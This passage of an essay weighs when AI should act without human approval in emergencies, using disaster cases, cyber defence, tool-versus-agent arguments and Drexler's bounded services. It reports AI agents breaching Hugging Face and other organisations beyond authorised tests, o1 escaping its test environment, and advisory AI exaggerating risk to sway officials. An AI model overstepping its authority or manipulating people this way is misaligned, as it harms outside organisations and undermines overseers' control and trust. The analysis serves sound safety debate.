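If people have time to decide, an AI that only answers questions can advise them. If a preset trigger is enough, officials can choose the response beforehand and have a fixed control system carry it out. If the AI's judgement is poor, letting it act may do more harm than the danger would.

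How reliable the AI has to be depends on what it can do. When approval always comes too late, the only choices are to let the AI act or to do nothing. In the terms of the approval inequality, p is the chance that the danger is real, F is the harm of a false action and H is the harm of doing nothing about a real danger. Acting does less harm on average when (1 − p)F is smaller than pH, which means when

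p > F / (F + H).

Suppose H is 100. If a mistaken text message does 5 units of harm, the AI should send one whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. If mistakenly shutting down a region's electricity does 900 units of harm, the chance has to be above 90% before the AI should do it. An AI with wide powers therefore has to be much surer of a danger before using them than one that only sends warnings.

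| Case | Did harm come faster than people could decide? | Would a fixed trigger have failed? | Was a machine reliable enough to go unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake warnings | Yes | No, a magnitude threshold works | Probably, for warnings and train brakes |
| Maeslant storm barrier | No, forecasts give hours | No, a water level works | Only with staff ready to repair faults |
| Kerr County flood | No, but senior officials were asleep | No, the gauge at Hunt would have served | Unknown |
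| Eaton fire in west Altadena | Unclear | Partly, since a policy of warning adjacent zones might have helped | Unknown |
| Firefighting drones | Not usually, since a 15-second approval would cost little | Yes, software has to tell wildfires from campfires | Not yet |

None of these cases meets all three conditions. Earthquake warnings come closest on speed, but the software doesn't have to devise a response. Grace calls systems that run unsupervised without pursuing a goal "autonomous tools". She thinks they suit only the limited range of tasks for which a designer can supply most of the direction beforehand.

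In the table, the fastest danger was also one of the easiest to plan for. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and any apparent pattern may come from how the cases were chosen. Engineers build automatic systems where a trigger is possible, so a fast danger with no workable trigger may cause casualties but provide no system to study.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler nevertheless expects such dangers to be rare. He accepts that the need for speed will push people to let AI take tactical actions, such as launching defensive missiles. But he argues that this pressure hardly applies to strategy, because people can spend years writing a strategy that includes very fast responses. US nuclear strategy, for example, reflects decades of planning and provides for swift counterstrikes. If an emergency did call for an unplanned response, an official could quickly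 choose from a short list of options prepared by AI.

Storm barriers and earthquake alerts fit this account well, but rare emergencies can do more harm overall than common ones. If a danger that no plan covers came once in fifty years and did a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary annual emergency, it would cause two-thirds of the total harm over that period. An official who has only seconds to pick from a list, and cannot check it, also adds little to the AI's judgement.

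### Where the comparison breaks down

A fixed trigger like the Maeslant Barrier's published threshold is less dependable against computer attackers than against the sea, because attackers can learn a threshold and stay just below it. If a hospital locks any account that copies more than 1,000 patient files in an hour, an attacker who knows the rule can copy 900 an hour and have 9,000 after ten hours. Such evasion makes it more likely that cyber defence will need judgement on the spot.

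Because the attacker can adapt, it is also more dangerous to let the AI act on its judgement unchecked. Someone who has studied the defending AI can look for inputs that mislead it, or imitate an attack to trick it into disconnecting the hospital's own computers. Anyone relying on the evidence from floods would therefore underestimate both the need for flexible judgement and the risk of relying on it.

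Storms and earthquakes recur, so engineers can test a rule on past events, though the test is useful only if the next event resembles them. There are many more cyber attacks to test on, but attackers change their methods when a defence works. The claim that AI must act autonomously matters most in unprecedented emergencies, for which there are no past cases to test on.

Supporters of autonomy can object that storm barriers and damage maps show little about systems far more capable than the people who run them. They are probably right, but the objection applies to the machines' successes as well as their failures, including both the Maeslant Barrier's closures and its faults. Evidence about the reliability of advanced AI therefore has to come from somewhere else.

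Human approval may also be less useful when the AI is more capable. Grace points out that a preview of a complicated plan has to leave out a lot. The preview helps if the AI knows which details might trouble the person but is unsure what she would think of them. If the AI is wrong about her values and has no sign of its error, it may omit the detail that would make her refuse. An order to evacuate one neighbourhood is much easier to review, because an official can understand all of it.

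Lessons about how organisations behave in disasters apply to other emergencies better than lessons about floods do. An attack on a hospital's computers could leave authority unclear, as in the Altadena fire, and staff overworked, as in the Kerr County flood. The hospital, its software suppliers and the police can't give one another orders, and the few people who understood the system would probably get more messages than they could read.

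A cyber attack in July 2026 shows how slowly information can move between organisations. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). These dates don't show how quickly anyone blocked the agents, so we can't tell from them whether faster defences would have helped. But tracing the attack to its probable source took until a week after it ended, and waiting for permission to act did not obviously cause the delay.

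### Cyber defence as the hardest comparison

Cyber defence is the strongest example for those who think AI must act alone. Malicious software can spread between computers in seconds, and attackers learn to get around fixed rules, so the first two conditions can both hold. When they do, the dispute is mostly about reliability.

Antivirus programs and email filters already isolate suspicious files and hold back messages without approval, and a person can usually reverse either action. If ignoring a real attack does 100 units of harm and wrongly isolating one laptop does 1, software should isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. Wrongly disconnecting the whole hospital might do 400 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 80%. The hospital could let a program isolate laptops by itself but require a person's approval to disconnect everything.

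Branwen notes that speed can also make mistakes harder to correct. High-frequency trading firms can't involve many people in their decisions, so when a program goes wrong, losses may mount before anyone understands the problem. He cites the trading firm Knight Capital's heavy losses as an unsurprising result.

A reliable AI must also stay within its authority, and the machines used in disasters provide little evidence about whether it would. The Maeslant Barrier can fail to close, but it can't choose another way to protect Rotterdam. In 2026, several AI agents chose methods that nobody had authorised. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar failure at another developer, whose tests were misconfigured.

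These agents were taking tests of cyber skill, so the incidents don't show how often a defensive system would exceed its authority. But defending a network requires many of the same skills and usually much wider access, so the incidents still make unchecked defence seem less safe. They also strengthen the argument that defence must be fast, since a human security team may now face many agents working at once.

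### Whether tools turn into agents

If AI isn't yet reliable enough to go unchecked, it could advise while people do the acting. Branwen argues that this arrangement is unstable. He borrows the idea of a "tool" from Holden Karnofsky, who compared future AI to Google Maps. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays that action for a person to take or ignore, while an agent carries it out.

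Branwen argues on economic grounds that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute. A driver would rather be driven than receive good directions. Similarly, residents of the trailer park want to be somewhere dry, and an accurate forecast is useful only if it helps them get there.

His example of how people lose their role is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made mistakes that a computer could exploit, including clicking on the wrong move. But chess may exaggerate how much people would lose their role in an emergency, because a chess computer has complete information about the board, while emergency software often has only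 partial information about the situation.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which examples to learn from and how long to work on a problem. It can also do whatever a tool does by limiting itself to giving answers, so with enough experience to learn when not to act, it should perform at least as well. For example, a damage-mapping system that could send a drone to photograph the buildings where its damage estimates were least certain would probably make fewer mistakes than one limited to a single satellite image. But this is a reason to let the system direct a drone, which is a much smaller power than ordering an evacuation.

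*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about planning. If someone asks an AI tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. If a county asked for the fastest way to warn the park, the answer could well be to let the software send the warning. The county could still refuse, but it would see how many minutes each refusal added.

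Developers may also create agents without meaning to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI tends to behave more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective. It cites o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. It also says AI companies are deliberately making agents because their users want them.

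Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to autonomous AI, but he expects competitive pressure for it to continue. The evidence from disaster agencies is mixed. BART trains brake automatically in response to earthquake alerts, but Rijkswaterstaat brought people back into the Maeslant Barrier's closure procedure when the automatic system proved less reliable than promised. Public agencies have no competitors and must answer for failures, so they may resist the pressure longer than trading firms or armies do.

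### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler agrees that someone could build powerful agents, but denies that powerful AI has to take that form. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a limited task. In a recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this to how institutions run large projects. Competing AI models propose plans, and other models criticise them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out its parts within set limits on authority and budget, and monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. He has also called this arrangement an "open agency".

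In a flood-prone county, AI could draft several evacuation plans in the spring and test each for flaws before the county judge chose one. On the night of a flood, one system might book the buses and another might track which homes were empty. A system that only has to book eleven buses by midnight has little reason to acquire more money or resist shutdown, because neither would help it finish. Drexler thinks limiting systems to tasks like this removes much of the danger that writers associate with powerful agents.

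Drexler also thinks that human control need not slow a process down. People can cause delays if they take part in each step, but they can set the goals and monitor the process from outside without slowing it. He makes this argument about basic AI research and says that applications in the outside world raise different concerns. Even so, staff at the Maeslant Barrier already work in roughly this way.

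*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply written more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that AI has developed differently from the picture many readers took from the report. Training a separate model for each task would be wasteful, so developers train a few large general models and adapt them to each task at much lower cost. A fault in one general model could then spread to services throughout the economy. The reply adds that having few developers may make AI easier to control, which could roughly offset this danger.

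The AI critics Drexler proposes would catch fewer errors if they shared faults with the systems they check. Suppose a planning system overlooks a serious danger in 1 plan out of 100, and an independent critic misses 1 in 10 of those errors. Only 1 plan in 1,000 would then go ahead with an unnoticed danger. If the planner and the critic share a general model and its blind spots, the rate could stay close to 1 in 100. This would be a common-cause failure, like the one behind the false earthquake alert in Nevada. Drexler later recommended diverse training and opposing roles for the systems, but it is unclear how much diversity remains when they share the same base model.

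Bounded services may also have to deal with agents that aren't bounded. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* reports that Drexler expects somebody to build a dangerous general-purpose agent eventually, and hopes that AI services will by then help people detect and contain it. Services that advise people can handle detection and planning, but containment might have to start before anyone could approve it. Drexler's distinction between strategy and tactics allows for this if people authorise the response in advance. That works only if they can foresee roughly what the agent will do, so his case depends heavily on how often a prepared response will fit.

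### How an aid gains power by choosing what people see

An AI that only gives advice can still greatly influence what happens. Google Maps only lists routes, but Branwen points out that enough drivers follow them to change the traffic. He links this to Braess's paradox, in which drivers who each choose the fastest route can all end up with slower journeys. During an evacuation, an app that only suggested routes could still send thousands of cars down the same shortcut and block the road the buses need.

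An aid's influence also depends on what its developers train it to achieve. If they reward it for results, it will tend to give advice that maximizes the expected benefit, which is the chance that an official accepts the advice multiplied by the benefit if she does. It can increase the expected benefit by becoming more persuasive, even if the advice itself is no better. Suppose evacuating the park has a benefit of 10. If the duty officer agrees half the time when given an honest estimate of the risk, and nine times in ten when given an exaggerated one, exaggerating raises the expected benefit from 5 to 9.

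Drexler's remedy is to reward advice for the benefit it would bring if the official accepted it. The honest and exaggerated versions then both score 10, so exaggeration brings no advantage. But he warns that competition may still favour systems that manipulate people. A county that judged software by how often its dispatchers followed the advice would encourage such manipulation.

Even an aid with no incentive to persuade has to leave things out. Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong's concern that a summary may omit an important drawback or present a suggestion in its most attractive light. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16*, the next post in Grace's guide, argues that when a question has no simple answer, an oracle that chooses how to answer is "moonlighting as a sovereign".

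An agency could run an exercise to measure how much a software ranking influences dispatchers. It might give pairs of dispatchers the same sixty rescue calls and ten boats, but have the software rank the calls differently for each member of a pair. Other pairs would see identical rankings, to show how often dispatchers disagree even when the ranking is the same. If pairs with identical rankings sent nine of their ten boats to the same places, and pairs with different rankings matched on only three, the ranking would be changing the destination of about six boats in ten.
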